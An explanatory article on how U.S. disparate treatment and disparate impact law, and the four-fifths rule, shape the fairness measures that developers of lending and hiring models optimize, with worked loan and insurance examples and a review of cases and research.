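# How legal liability standards shape the fairness definitions that AI developers optimize

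## The two legal doctrines and the main fairness measures

Banks, employers, landlords and insurers use statistical models to decide whom to accept and on what terms. Discrimination law covers many of those decisions, whether a person or a program makes them. In the United States, the main federal statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs employment, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. None of them defines fairness mathematically. Computer scientists have proposed many mathematical definitions. A developer who wants to build a fair model, or to defend one in court, has to choose among them, because a training procedure can only optimize a quantity that is defined mathematically.

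Choosing a fairness measure is difficult because the law penalizes both some unequal results and some uses of forbidden information, and a change that evens out a model's results may itself depend on forbidden information. Official guidance on which measure to use is scarce. According to Xiang in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, the closest a federal body had come to defining algorithmic bias by 2021 was a housing rule proposed in 2019. It would have shielded models that used no protected trait (a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination) and no close substitute for one. The Department of Housing and Urban Development cut that passage from the final rule as premature. Developers therefore have to guess which measures a court would credit. Xiang and Raji (2019) point out in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*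 that developers have an incentive to adopt a measure only if judges, juries or agencies would accept it as evidence.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, whether openly or through a stand-in chosen for that purpose. Under Title VII, an employer may not refuse to hire a person "because of" that person's race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Other statutes add traits such as age and disability. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) includes an example in its survey of 15 legal actions over algorithms. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency responsible for Title VII, alleged that recruiting software at the company iTutor rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The company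 settled. If the allegation was right, age was the reason for each rejection, which would be clear without comparing group averages.

Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice that the company cannot justify or could have avoided. The founding case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma or passing scores on intelligence tests for certain jobs at its generating plant. The requirements applied to everyone but disproportionately excluded Black workers, and the company had not designed them to measure whether a person could learn a particular job. The Court ruled against the company, holding that Title VII also prohibits practices that are "fair in form but discriminatory in operation" unless they are justified by business necessity.

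Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a dispute over firefighters' promotions, sets out the order of argument:

1. The person who complains shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer may defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person who complains can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an available alternative with less disparate impact that serves its legitimate needs.

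Lawyers call the alternative in the last step a "less discriminatory alternative." For a lender or employer that uses a predictive model, this would be another model.

A disparity can therefore start a case but does not decide it. Title VII also expressly does not require an employer to give any group preferential treatment because of a numerical imbalance in its workforce. Business necessity can excuse a disparate impact, but it is not a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination.

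### Four measures in symbols

Suppose a lender has applicants from two groups, $A$ and $B$. Let $G$ be an applicant's group, let $Y=1$ if the applicant would repay, and let $\hat Y=1$ if the lender approves the loan.

Demographic parity means equal selection rates, where a selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable decision:

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid G=B).$$

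Legal practice usually uses a related but looser measure, the adverse impact ratio, which is the selection rate of the less favoured group divided by that of the more favoured group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from the 1978 federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny.

Equalized odds brings in the outcome. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it partly out of dissatisfaction with demographic parity. It holds when

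$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=A)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,\,G=B)\quad\text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

With $y=1$, this equalizes the true positive rate, which is the share who get a loan among people who would repay. With $y=0$, it equalizes the false positive rate, which is the share who get a loan among people who would default. Hardt and colleagues call a weaker version "equal opportunity"; it covers only the people who would repay.

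Calibration concerns scores. If $S$ is the score that a model assigns, then a given score should mean the same chance of repayment in every group:

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=A)=\Pr(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=B)\quad\text{for every } s.$$

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this form. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a stricter form that also requires the score to be an accurate probability, so that within each group, about 90% of applicants with a score of 0.9 repay.

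Counterfactual invariance is a property of single decisions. Write $f(x,g)$ for the model's output on an applicant from group $g$ whose application otherwise contains $x$. The model is invariant if

$$f(x,A)=f(x,B)\quad\text{for every } x.$$

In a written application, the test may change a cue to the trait, such as the applicant's name. Chien and colleagues describe audits of this kind in litigation, where plaintiffs submit profiles that differ only in a protected characteristic and compare the results. The test is easy to run because the formula holds everything else in the file fixed. This also limits the test, because a person's group may have shaped the income, address or schooling recorded in $x$.

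The measures need different data, so a developer or an opponent may be unable to use some of them. Selection rates require only a record of decisions and of each applicant's group. Equalized odds and calibration also require outcomes, and a lender never observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Counterfactual invariance requires access to the model but no real applicants. The law also affects the choice of measure, because it influences whether developers have group labels and are willing to use them. Xiang reports that fear of liability for using protected traits has led practitioners to avoid measuring bias, and that they rarely have demographic data outside fields where the law requires its collection.

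### Two groups of loan applicants

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 800 in group A and 600 in group B would repay. A predictor that is never wrong would approve exactly those applicants.

This predictor meets equalized odds because in both groups every applicant who would repay gets a loan and no applicant who would default does. It is also calibrated, because in either group an approval means certain repayment and a refusal means certain default. But the selection rates are 80% and 60%, so the adverse impact ratio is 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, below the four-fifths threshold. Hardt and colleagues used the perfect predictor to object to demographic parity, arguing that a decision matching the actual outcome can hardly be discriminatory. This objection is strong if the outcomes are themselves a fair standard, but weaker if past discrimination is part of why fewer people in group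 B can repay.

To reach 0.8 the lender has two pure strategies. It can lift group B's selection rate to 64% by approving 40 more people there, all of whom would default. The false positive rate in B then rises from 0 to 40/400, or 10%, while in A it stays at 0. Or the lender can cut group A's rate to 75% by refusing 50 people who would repay. The true positive rate in A falls from 100% to 750/800, or 93.75%, and stays at 100% in B. Mixtures work as well. If the lender approves $m$ defaulters in B and refuses $n$ repayers in A, it reaches the threshold when

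$$\frac{600+m}{800-n}\ge 0.8,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m+0.8\,n\ge 40.$$

Every solution breaks equalized odds, which the original predictor satisfied, and also breaks calibration if one treats approval and refusal as two scores. With the 40 extra approvals, 93.75% of approved applicants in B repay, compared with all of those in A. With the 50 extra refusals, a fifth of the refused applicants in A would have repaid, compared with none in B. Full demographic parity would require many more errors, either 200 approvals of defaulters in B or 200 refusals of good borrowers in A.

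Raising the ratio also poses a legal problem. If the lender's predictor is perfect, there are no errors to correct, so the lender can raise the ratio only by treating members of one group differently, directly or through an input that tracks the group. The U.S. Code prohibits the direct method in employment testing, where employers may not adjust scores or use different cutoffs on the basis of race or sex.

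### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

No lending model predicts perfectly, so a developer cannot have both calibration and equalized odds. The public learned of this conflict through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were equally likely to reoffend.

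Both were right, and Chouldechova showed why they could be. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, the share of its members with the outcome in question. Let PPV be the share of the model's positive predictions that turn out correct, and TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates. Then in any group

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their true and false positive rates cannot both match unless every positive prediction is correct. Among 6,150 defendants in data from Broward County, Florida, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so any tool with equal PPV would have had unequal error rates, whatever its design or cutoff.

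Kleinberg and colleagues proved the corresponding result for scores. Unless a model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, it cannot meet all three of these conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores for the two groups' positive cases, and equal average scores for their negative cases. A model can approximately meet all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

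The loan numbers show why. Let $u$ be the average score of applicants who would repay and $v$ the average score of those who would default, and suppose both averages are the same in the two groups. Under strict calibration, each group's average score equals its repayment rate. For group A this gives $0.8=0.8u+0.2v$, or $v=4(1-u)$. For group B it gives $0.6=0.6u+0.4v$, or $v=1.5(1-u)$. Both equations hold only when $u=1$ and $v=0$, which is perfect prediction.

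A realistic model might give the lender only two scores, 0.9 and 0.4, each an accurate probability of repayment in both groups. In A, 800 applicants score 0.9 and 200 score 0.4, so 800 would repay (720 + 80). In B, 400 score 0.9 and 600 score 0.4, so 600 would repay (360 + 240). If the lender approves everyone with a 0.9, an applicant who would repay has a 90% chance of approval in A but only 60% in B. Although the scores are accurate in both groups, the lender rejects good borrowers in B far more often because the model is worse at distinguishing them from bad ones.

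A model that approves 90% of repayers and 15% of defaulters in each group has equal error rates, but it violates calibration because 96% of approved applicants repay in group A and 90% in group B. The table below compares the five lenders, with group A's figure first in each cell.

| Lender's rule | Approved | Adverse impact ratio | True positive rate | False positive rate | Approved who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
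| Perfect predictor | 800 / 600 | 0.75 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Approve 40 defaulters in B | 800 / 640 | 0.80 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 10% | 100% / 93.75% |
| Refuse 50 repayers in A | 750 / 600 | 0.80 | 93.75% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Two accurate scores | 800 / 400 | 0.50 | 90% / 60% | 40% / 10% | 90% / 90% |
| Equal error rates | 750 / 600 | 0.80 | 90% / 90% | 15% / 15% | 96% / 90% |

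A developer who looked only at the adverse impact ratio could improve it by making predictions less accurate. In the table, the model with equal error rates makes mistakes about both groups and has an adverse impact ratio of 0.80, while the predictor that makes no mistakes has a ratio of 0.75. The ratio moves closer to 1 as a lender's approvals depend less on repayment. A lender who tossed a coin for every applicant would achieve both demographic parity and equalized odds.

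### How the law reaches a developer

Few developers learn their legal obligations from a judgment against their own product. At least six of the 15 actions that Chien and colleagues studied had ended in settlement by May 2025. In another, New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card's credit algorithm and found no unlawful discrimination. The industry is affected mostly by the threat of a lawsuit from an applicant, a class of applicants or a government agency, including the risk of having to hand over data and models to an opponent.

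Settlements can set more specific requirements than the law does. SafeRent, a company that scores prospective tenants, agreed in 2024 to pay $2.28 million and change how it scores people with housing vouchers. Meta agreed in 2022 to build a system that narrows the demographic gap between the audience eligible to see a housing advertisement and the audience that sees it. The Fair Housing Act does not contain this measure. The parties negotiated it, which gave Meta's engineers a number to optimize.

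Companies also face legal pressure when no one has accused them of discrimination. Supervisors examine banks routinely, and a lender that expects an examination keeps figures ready. Some legislatures require audits, as New York City did for automated hiring tools in its Local Law 144. An employer that buys screening software remains exposed to claims from its own applicants, so it has reason to make test results a term of the contract. For a small vendor, such terms may be the only way the law affects its work. A contested disparate impact lawsuit can go through all three steps of the legal test, but a buyer's check is more likely to end with a number, and the selection rate is the easiest one to produce.

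Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to stop. The Federal Trade Commission did so in August 2026 (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*), and by October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). Private plaintiffs can still sue under Title VII, and many states have their own disparate impact rules.

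### Doctrines as burdens of proof

No fairness measure is simply equivalent to a legal doctrine, even where the two look alike. A measure describes a property of a model and a population, while a doctrine allocates burdens of proof by determining who has to show what, in which order, and who loses if the showing fails. Xiang and Raji criticize the machine learning literature for equating disparate impact with unequal outcomes, because showing unequal outcomes is only the first step of a disparate impact case.

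Suppose a court applied the three steps to the lenders in the table. The perfect predictor's ratio of 0.75 might well satisfy the first step. The lender would answer that its approvals match repayment exactly, and the challenger would then need an alternative that served the business as well with a smaller disparity. None exists, because any change would add bad loans or reject good ones, so the lender would probably win. The lender with two accurate scores uses a rule that makes 440 wrong decisions about 2,000 applicants, while the rule with equal error rates makes 230. If a challenger could show that the better model was available and that the lender had refused it, the lender would probably lose despite its perfect calibration. The outcome depends on what other models the lender could have used, which no formula applied to a single model can measure.

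Disparate treatment is even harder to express as a formula, because it depends on why the company acted. When there is no direct evidence of motive, the plaintiff typically shows that a qualified applicant was turned down, the employer offers a legitimate reason, and the plaintiff tries to prove that this reason is a pretext. Hardt and colleagues call measures such as demographic parity and equalized odds "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint statistics of decisions, outcomes and groups. If one lender includes postcodes to keep group B out and another includes them because they predict repayment, only the first has committed disparate treatment, but the two lenders may have identical statistics.

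Counterfactual invariance comes closer to the doctrine because it tests whether the trait changes the decision, but the two still differ. The lender who chose postcodes to exclude group B would pass the test, because the trait itself is not an input to the model. An employer can also fail the test without breaking the law, because the U.S. Code sometimes allows open reliance on sex, religion or national origin as a genuine occupational qualification.

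The burden of proof can also change while the fairness statistics stay the same. In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court, in a case about jobs at Alaskan salmon canneries, held that an employer defending a disparity had only to produce evidence of a business justification, while the workers kept the burden of persuading the court. Two years later Congress amended Title VII to require the employer to demonstrate business necessity. In June 2026 the Justice Department advised the EEOC that the agency's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), the department's opinion places on plaintiffs the burden of proving a practice unreasonable, but it does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims. If courts adopted the opinion's reading, an employer with an adverse impact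 ratio of 0.75 would have an easier case to defend, even with the same model and applicants.

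## Disparate treatment and models that ignore protected traits

Disparate treatment depends on motive, which an engineer cannot compute, but an engineer can delete race, sex and other protected traits from a model's inputs. Development teams therefore tend to bar models from using protected traits as inputs, a rule computer scientists call "fairness through unawareness." Chien and colleagues found that papers on algorithmic fairness also tend to equate disparate treatment with the use of protected variables.

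Leaving protected traits out of a model also makes a company easier to defend. Xiang imagines an employer whose model uses an applicant's college major and years of relevant experience to predict their first-year performance review. Suppose the employer rejects a woman with an economics degree and she sues. The employer can answer that computer science graduates earned better reviews in the past. She must then prove that this reason is a pretext, but a model with ordinary inputs and a sensible business objective gives her little evidence of that, even if the past reviews were biased. She would have much better evidence if sex had been one of the inputs.

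Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination*, argues that discrimination law works as a side constraint, which limits how a company may pursue its goals, rather than as a quantity to maximize. A rule that a model must not use protected traits as inputs is such a constraint, and a developer can check it without knowing any applicant's group or outcome. But Nachbar also points out that almost every discrimination law requires an inquiry into purpose, and a list of inputs does not show the developer's purpose.

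### The argument for removing race

The usual reasoning goes like this:

1. The law forbids decisions based on race.
2. A model that takes race as an input makes decisions based on race.
3. Developers must therefore remove race from the inputs.

The opening statement is roughly right, but the statutes forbid treating someone worse "because of" a trait, which is stricter than "based on." Courts have sometimes accepted the open use of a trait. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a due process challenge to the use of sex in COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The court reasoned that ignoring sex would cause the tool to misclassify both men and women. As Xiang notes, Loomis had not brought an equal protection claim, so the case does not show how the court would have ruled on discrimination.

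The claim that a model with race as an input decides on the basis of race is weaker. A model can receive a field and give it no weight, or use it only to interpret another input correctly. Even if both statements were true, it would follow only that a developer has to remove race, not that removing it is enough. The lender who chose postcodes to keep out group B committed disparate treatment even though its model had no field for the group.

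### Four uses of a protected trait

A ban on "using race" might cover four activities that the law treats differently: giving the model a person's race when it makes a decision, using race in training, using it in testing, and relying on proxies for it.

The law is clearest when a model uses a protected trait to make decisions about individuals. The regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits creditors from considering protected traits in any aspect of a credit transaction, and Title VII prohibits using different cutoff scores for different protected groups in employment tests. A developer who uses race as an input to a lending or hiring model takes an obvious legal risk, even if it makes the model much more accurate. Scholars still disagree about whether a company may use protected traits to correct a disparity.

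No settled rule covers a developer who uses a protected trait only in training. Xiang doubts that the trait's mere presence in the training data would prove intent to discriminate, especially if the developer included it to offset biased records. For example, a company whose managers had promoted women less often than equally qualified men could model the managers' decisions about men, apply that model to the women's files, and train on the corrected promotions. But Xiang also warns that a court that found a model's use of the trait suspicious would have little reason to consider its use in the training data harmless.

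Testing a finished model by group has the strongest legal support, because neither side can argue a disparate impact claim without group labels. Companies worry that labels held for testing could reach the people who build the model, so some lenders have separate staff keep them.

A company's purpose in using a proxy matters. Choosing a proxy in order to exclude a group is disparate treatment, and good intentions do not make a proxy neutral. Texas guarantees places at its public universities to students in the top tenth of their high school class, a rule that never mentions race. A rejected applicant argued that the University of Texas should rely more on this plan and stop considering race openly. In 2016 the U.S. Supreme Court remarked that the plan's basic purpose was to raise minority enrolment, so she could not assume that relying on it more would make admissions more race-neutral. The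 remark was not binding, because she had not challenged the plan itself. An input that predicts repayment and happens to correlate with race is usually a matter for disparate impact law. Federal statutes do not specify how strong the correlation must be for the input to count as a proxy.

### How other inputs encode the trait

Removing a protected trait from a model's inputs does not remove its influence if other inputs carry the same information. Amazon abandoned a résumé filter that it had trained on past hiring decisions after finding that the filter penalized graduates of women's colleges. According to Xiang, "chess club" raised an applicant's score and "women's chess club" lowered it.

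A developer could delete such obvious proxies, but many weak ones can together predict the protected trait. Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and each of a model's yes/no inputs is "yes" for 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Guessing a person's group from one input would be right 60% of the time. With 25 inputs, guessing A whenever most of them are "yes" would be right about 85% of the time, and with 101 inputs about 98%. These figures assume that the inputs are independent within each group. Real inputs overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly, but models can also have many more of them. Xiang mentions an American child welfare model that could draw on more than 800 variables per person.

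The missing trait also distorts how a model weighs the inputs that remain. Let $G$ be 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A, and suppose the outcome follows

$$Y=\beta_0+\beta_1X+\beta_2G+\varepsilon.$$

If the developer drops $G$ and fits a straight line on $X$ alone, then with enough data the coefficient on $X$ approaches

$$\beta_1+\beta_2\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the slope from regressing $G$ on $X$. Statisticians call the extra term omitted-variable bias. Xiang gives the example of a model that predicts deaths from patients' weight without knowing their sex. If women die at lower rates and also weigh less, the model exaggerates the danger of weight, and a heavy woman appears to be at greater risk than she is.

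### When blindness harms the protected group

In a hypothetical from Xiang, reckless drivers tend to choose red cars, but some Asian drivers choose red because it is a lucky colour. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 drivers of red cars, each accident costs $10,000, and the insurer charges every driver the expected cost.

| Drivers of red cars | Number | Accidents a year | Accident rate | Premium, blind model | Premium, model with group |
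|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 200 | 10 | 5% | $1,300 | $500 |
| Other | 800 | 120 | 15% | $1,300 | $1,500 |

There were 130 accidents among the 1,000 drivers, so an insurer using the blind model charges everyone for a 13% risk. The model is not calibrated within either group, because the actual risk is 5% for Asian drivers and 15% for the others. As a result, Asian drivers pay $800 too much and the others pay $200 too little. Adding race as an input corrects both premiums, but then two people with the same car pay different amounts because of race. An input that recorded why someone had bought a red car would avoid the problem, but Xiang says the insurer would have to ask, and drivers would have a strong reason to lie.

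In other cases, ignoring a protected trait helps the disadvantaged group. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on how plaintiffs prove discrimination describes a bank that predicts applicants' incomes knowing only their gender. The most accurate model predicts the average man's income for every man and the average woman's for every woman. Without gender, the bank would predict the same income for everyone, which is less accurate but better for women who want loans. So a developer cannot tell in advance whether removing a trait will help a group, and has to use group labels to compare the models with and without it.

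### Training with the trait and predicting without it

Some researchers tried to narrow the gap in selection rates while keeping models blind to the protected trait. Their methods use the trait during training but do not give it to the finished model. One common version penalizes correlation between the trait and the model's output. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, called these methods disparate learning processes and argued that they bring back unequal treatment in a less visible form.

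If the other inputs $x$ reveal the trait completely, some function $g$ recovers it as $z=g(x)$. Any model $f(x,z)$ that openly uses the trait then has a blind twin,

$$\tilde f(x)=f(x,g(x)),$$

which makes the same decision about every person. Lipton and colleagues saw no reason for the law to be less suspicious of the twin. They also pointed out that developers could game such a method by adding inputs that predict the trait but have little to do with the outcome.

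More often the inputs only partly reveal the trait, and the method can then harm members of the group it is supposed to help. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 applicants for jobs at an employer that had previously hired on experience alone. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women tended to have longer hair. A published training method nearly equalized hiring rates by rewarding long hair. Several women with at least 12 years of experience lost jobs they would have got under the old rule because their hair was short, while several less experienced men with long hair were hired.

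The researchers then used real records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme at a large American university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so they added bias by changing a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections in the training labels. Gender was hard to predict from the other inputs. Even so, the training method changed 43 test applicants from admitted to rejected, including five women whose files resembled those of male applicants. Five is a small number out of roughly 4,500 test applicants, and the bias was artificial, so the experiment does not show how common the harm is.

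Lipton and colleagues also proved that such a method can never be more accurate than separate cutoffs for each group that produce the same selection rates. Once a school has fixed how many people it will admit from each group, it chooses most accurately by admitting those with the best predicted chances in each. A blind model that admits the same number from each group but chooses different people must pass over stronger candidates for weaker ones within a group. The proof assumes that the school knows everyone's true chances, which no real school does.

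In the admissions data, an ordinary model had an adverse impact ratio of 0.714. The training method, which kept the trait out of the final decision, raised it to at most 0.776, still below the four-fifths threshold. Separate cutoffs reached 0.783 at the same accuracy, and nearly 1 with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy. But Title VII forbids separate cutoffs in employment tests, so an employer in this position could not use the more accurate method, and the training method would still leave it with a ratio low enough to invite scrutiny.

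Later critics objected that such corrections can hurt some of the people they are meant to help. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, considers the incentives that the admissions model would create. The model favoured applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. It would therefore disadvantage a woman who wanted to study machine learning, and could reinforce the segregation it was meant to reduce. Xiang similarly argues that a correction using postcodes as a stand-in for race may help minority residents of mostly minority areas but hurt minority residents of other areas.

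One legal advantage of these methods is that the finished model applies the same rule to everyone. Lipton and colleagues themselves compared them to designing a fair test in advance, which fits the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Ricci*, the firefighters' case. The comparison is reasonable for the form of the rule, but such a rule would not help a short-haired woman with 12 years of experience.

### The 2019 housing proposal

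HUD (2019), the federal Department of Housing and Urban Development, proposed to write a version of blindness into its rules on disparate impact. A lender or landlord accused of causing a disparity with an algorithmic model could defeat the claim in any of three ways:

1. Show that the model's inputs are not substitutes or close proxies for a protected trait, and that the model predicts risk or serves another valid objective.
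2. Show that a recognized third party is responsible for the model and that the defendant uses it as intended.
3. Show that a neutral third party has analysed the model and found it statistically sound, predictive and free of such substitutes.

Disparate impact does not depend on intent, so the proposal took a test that engineers had derived from disparate treatment and applied it to disparate impact. HUD reasoned that if a defendant could go through the model piece by piece and show that no single factor caused the disparity, then the model had not caused it. This does not follow. In the example with 25 weak proxies, no single input reveals much about anyone's group, but together they identify it 85% of the time. Upturn (2019), a research and advocacy group, told HUD that models without close proxies can still have discriminatory effects. Xiang adds that the proposal never defined "close"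 and that, without a minimum accuracy, almost any model would count as predictive.

HUD denied that it was creating a special exemption for algorithms and said that a plaintiff could rebut the first defence by showing that an input was correlated with a protected class. Read literally, this would have left little of the defence, since many inputs to a credit model correlate at least slightly with race. Critics expected courts to read the rebuttal more narrowly. The digital rights group EFF warned that a successful defence would end a lawsuit even if the model's results were blatantly discriminatory. The proposal also said that HUD's rules did not require anyone to collect data on protected traits and that not collecting it would not count against a company. A developer could therefore have removed the close proxies and relied on the defence without measuring outcomes by group.

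The final rule of September 2020, which left out the passage on algorithms, never took effect. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked it the following month, and in 2023 HUD reinstated its 2013 standard, which has no special defence for models (HUD, 2026). In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts. The proposal was still pending in late April (Lehman, 2026). Deleting the regulations would not by itself end disparate impact claims over housing, because the U.S. Supreme Court recognized them under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but it would leave developers without federal regulations on what makes a housing model defensible.

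### Blindness and counterfactual invariance

A blind model passes any test that changes only the field for the protected trait, but it may fail when the test changes a cue. Divide an application into the cues to a person's group, $c$, and everything else, $r$. Invariance to cues requires

$$f(c_A,r)=f(c_B,r)\quad\text{for every } r,$$

where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the cues for groups A and B. Blindness does not guarantee this, because the model still reads $c$.

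The difference between blindness and invariance matters most for models that read text. The Stanford AI Lab cites research in which models' toxicity scores for comments changed when researchers replaced one identity term with another, as in "I'm gay" and "I'm straight." Such a model can treat the two sentences differently without a field for sexual orientation. Amazon's filter had the same defect, since adding "women's" to "chess club" changed the score. Testers look for this defect by swapping the name on an application, but each swap covers only the cue they thought to change. A model can also be invariant without being blind, if it receives the trait and gives it no weight.

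One difficulty with invariance is deciding what else should change along with the trait. Xiang distinguishes between whether a company would have hired a woman if it had perceived her as a man and whether it would have hired her if she had been born male. Experimenters can study the first question by sending out matching résumés with different names. The second is much harder to answer because she might have chosen a different major or career if she had been born male, and some philosophers and statisticians doubt that it has an answer.

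Some researchers try to settle the matter by drawing a causal diagram and marking the routes from the trait to the decision that they consider unfair. A route through test scores might be acceptable if the scores measure ability equally well in every group, but not if they understate the ability of minority applicants. Xiang expects courts to be sceptical of developers who make this choice themselves, because whether a causal route amounts to discrimination is a legal question.

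## Selection rates and the four-fifths ratio

Causal tests depend on disputed judgements about which causal paths from a trait to a decision are unfair. Comparing selection rates avoids those judgements, and the comparison developers know best is the four-fifths ratio. Officials devised it in the 1970s to help choose which employers to investigate. Developers now train models to satisfy it, although Congress never wrote it into Title VII.

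### The origin of the 80% threshold

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972. They found no official reason for the 80% figure, only an anecdotal account that some drafters wanted 70%, others wanted 90%, and they settled on the midpoint. The drafters also wanted investigations to begin with a statistical test, but the state's field staff could not run one. The 80% rule was simple enough for the staff to calculate, and they needed a significance test only if an employer fell below it.

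In 1978 four federal agencies, including the EEOC and the Justice Department, adopted the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC then had as many as 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to set priorities. In questions and answers that followed the Guidelines, the agencies explained that the ratio was "not intended as a legal definition." A smaller gap could still count as adverse impact if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap might not if there were few applicants.

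The ratio mattered to employers because, under the Guidelines, a selection procedure with adverse impact was discriminatory unless the employer had validated it, which means showing that it is related to the job. A procedure without adverse impact needed no validity study. An employer can validate a test with data showing that scores predict performance, or by showing that the test's content represents the work or that it measures a characteristic the job requires. Validation is laborious. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department opinion against the Guidelines, counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the method.

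An employer with a ratio of 0.79 might therefore need an expensive study, while an employer with a ratio of 0.81 could usually keep using a test that revealed nothing about applicants' ability. Raghavan and Kim argue in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that this gave employers a strong incentive to stay above the threshold. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that the exemption brings race into the evaluation of nearly every employment practice, because an employer often cannot tell whether it qualifies until it has compared its results by group.

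### From rule of thumb to training target

Feldman and colleagues brought the rule into research on algorithmic fairness in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). In the notation of the loan example, they defined a data set as having disparate impact if

$$\frac{\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid G=B)}{\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid G=A)}\le 0.8,$$

where $A$ is the majority group. Watkins and Chen object that this gives a single screening test the name of a whole body of law. The formula has no exception for small samples and leaves out the employer's justification. The majority's selection rate is also always in the denominator, so an employer that rejected most majority applicants and accepted everyone else would pass.

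Programmers then built the formula into fairness toolkits, software packages that calculate fairness measures for any model. This let developers apply it in fields where it had no legal basis. Watkins and Chen point out that the federal fair lending regulations do not mention the four-fifths rule in connection with disparate impact. The Justice Department warns in its manual on discrimination by recipients of federal money that the rule does not suit every type of disparity, even in employment. A lender can still run a toolkit on its credit model and get a result labelled "disparate impact."

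Hiring vendors usually use a less automated process. According to Raghavan and Kim, a vendor builds a model and compares selection rates across groups. If the vendor finds a significant difference, it removes the inputs that contribute to it, then rebuilds and retests the model, repeating these steps until the model passes. Vendors describe this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination. They also have a legal motive, because a plaintiff may be unable to make an initial case against a model that passes the test a court is likely to use.

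Researchers have automated the process by adding the ratio to the training problem. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the selection rates that a model $f$ produces, with $B$ as the group that has the lower rate. The developer solves

$$\max_f\ \Pr(\hat Y=Y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{s_B}{s_A}\ge 0.8.$$

The most accurate solution uses separate cutoffs for the two groups. Suppose the groups are equally large and $q$ is an applicant's true chance of success. Accepting the applicant is correct with probability $q$ and rejecting them is correct with probability $1-q$, so without the constraint the best rule is to accept anyone with $q$ above ½. With the constraint, the best rule is to accept applicants when

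$$q>\tfrac12+0.8\mu\ \text{ in group } A,\qquad q>\tfrac12-\mu\ \text{ in group } B,$$

where the solver raises $\mu$ from zero until the ratio reaches 0.8. If $\mu$ is 0.05, applicants in group A need a 54% chance of success and applicants in group B need 45%. Title VII rules out this solution for employment tests, and a model without the group label can only approximate it through correlated inputs, as in Lipton and colleagues' simulation of job applicants.

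Raising $\mu$ further would reduce accuracy, so the solver stops when the ratio on the training data is almost exactly 0.80. This leaves no margin, so even if future applicants come from the same population, chance variation will put their ratio below 0.80 about half the time.

### How courts treat the ratio

A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for liability. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court observed that the four-fifths rule had been criticized on technical grounds and had been no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. The Ninth Circuit called the rule "not legally binding" in *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), and the Third Circuit wrote in *Stagi v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (2010) that it had "not been particularly persuasive" as a precondition for a claim.

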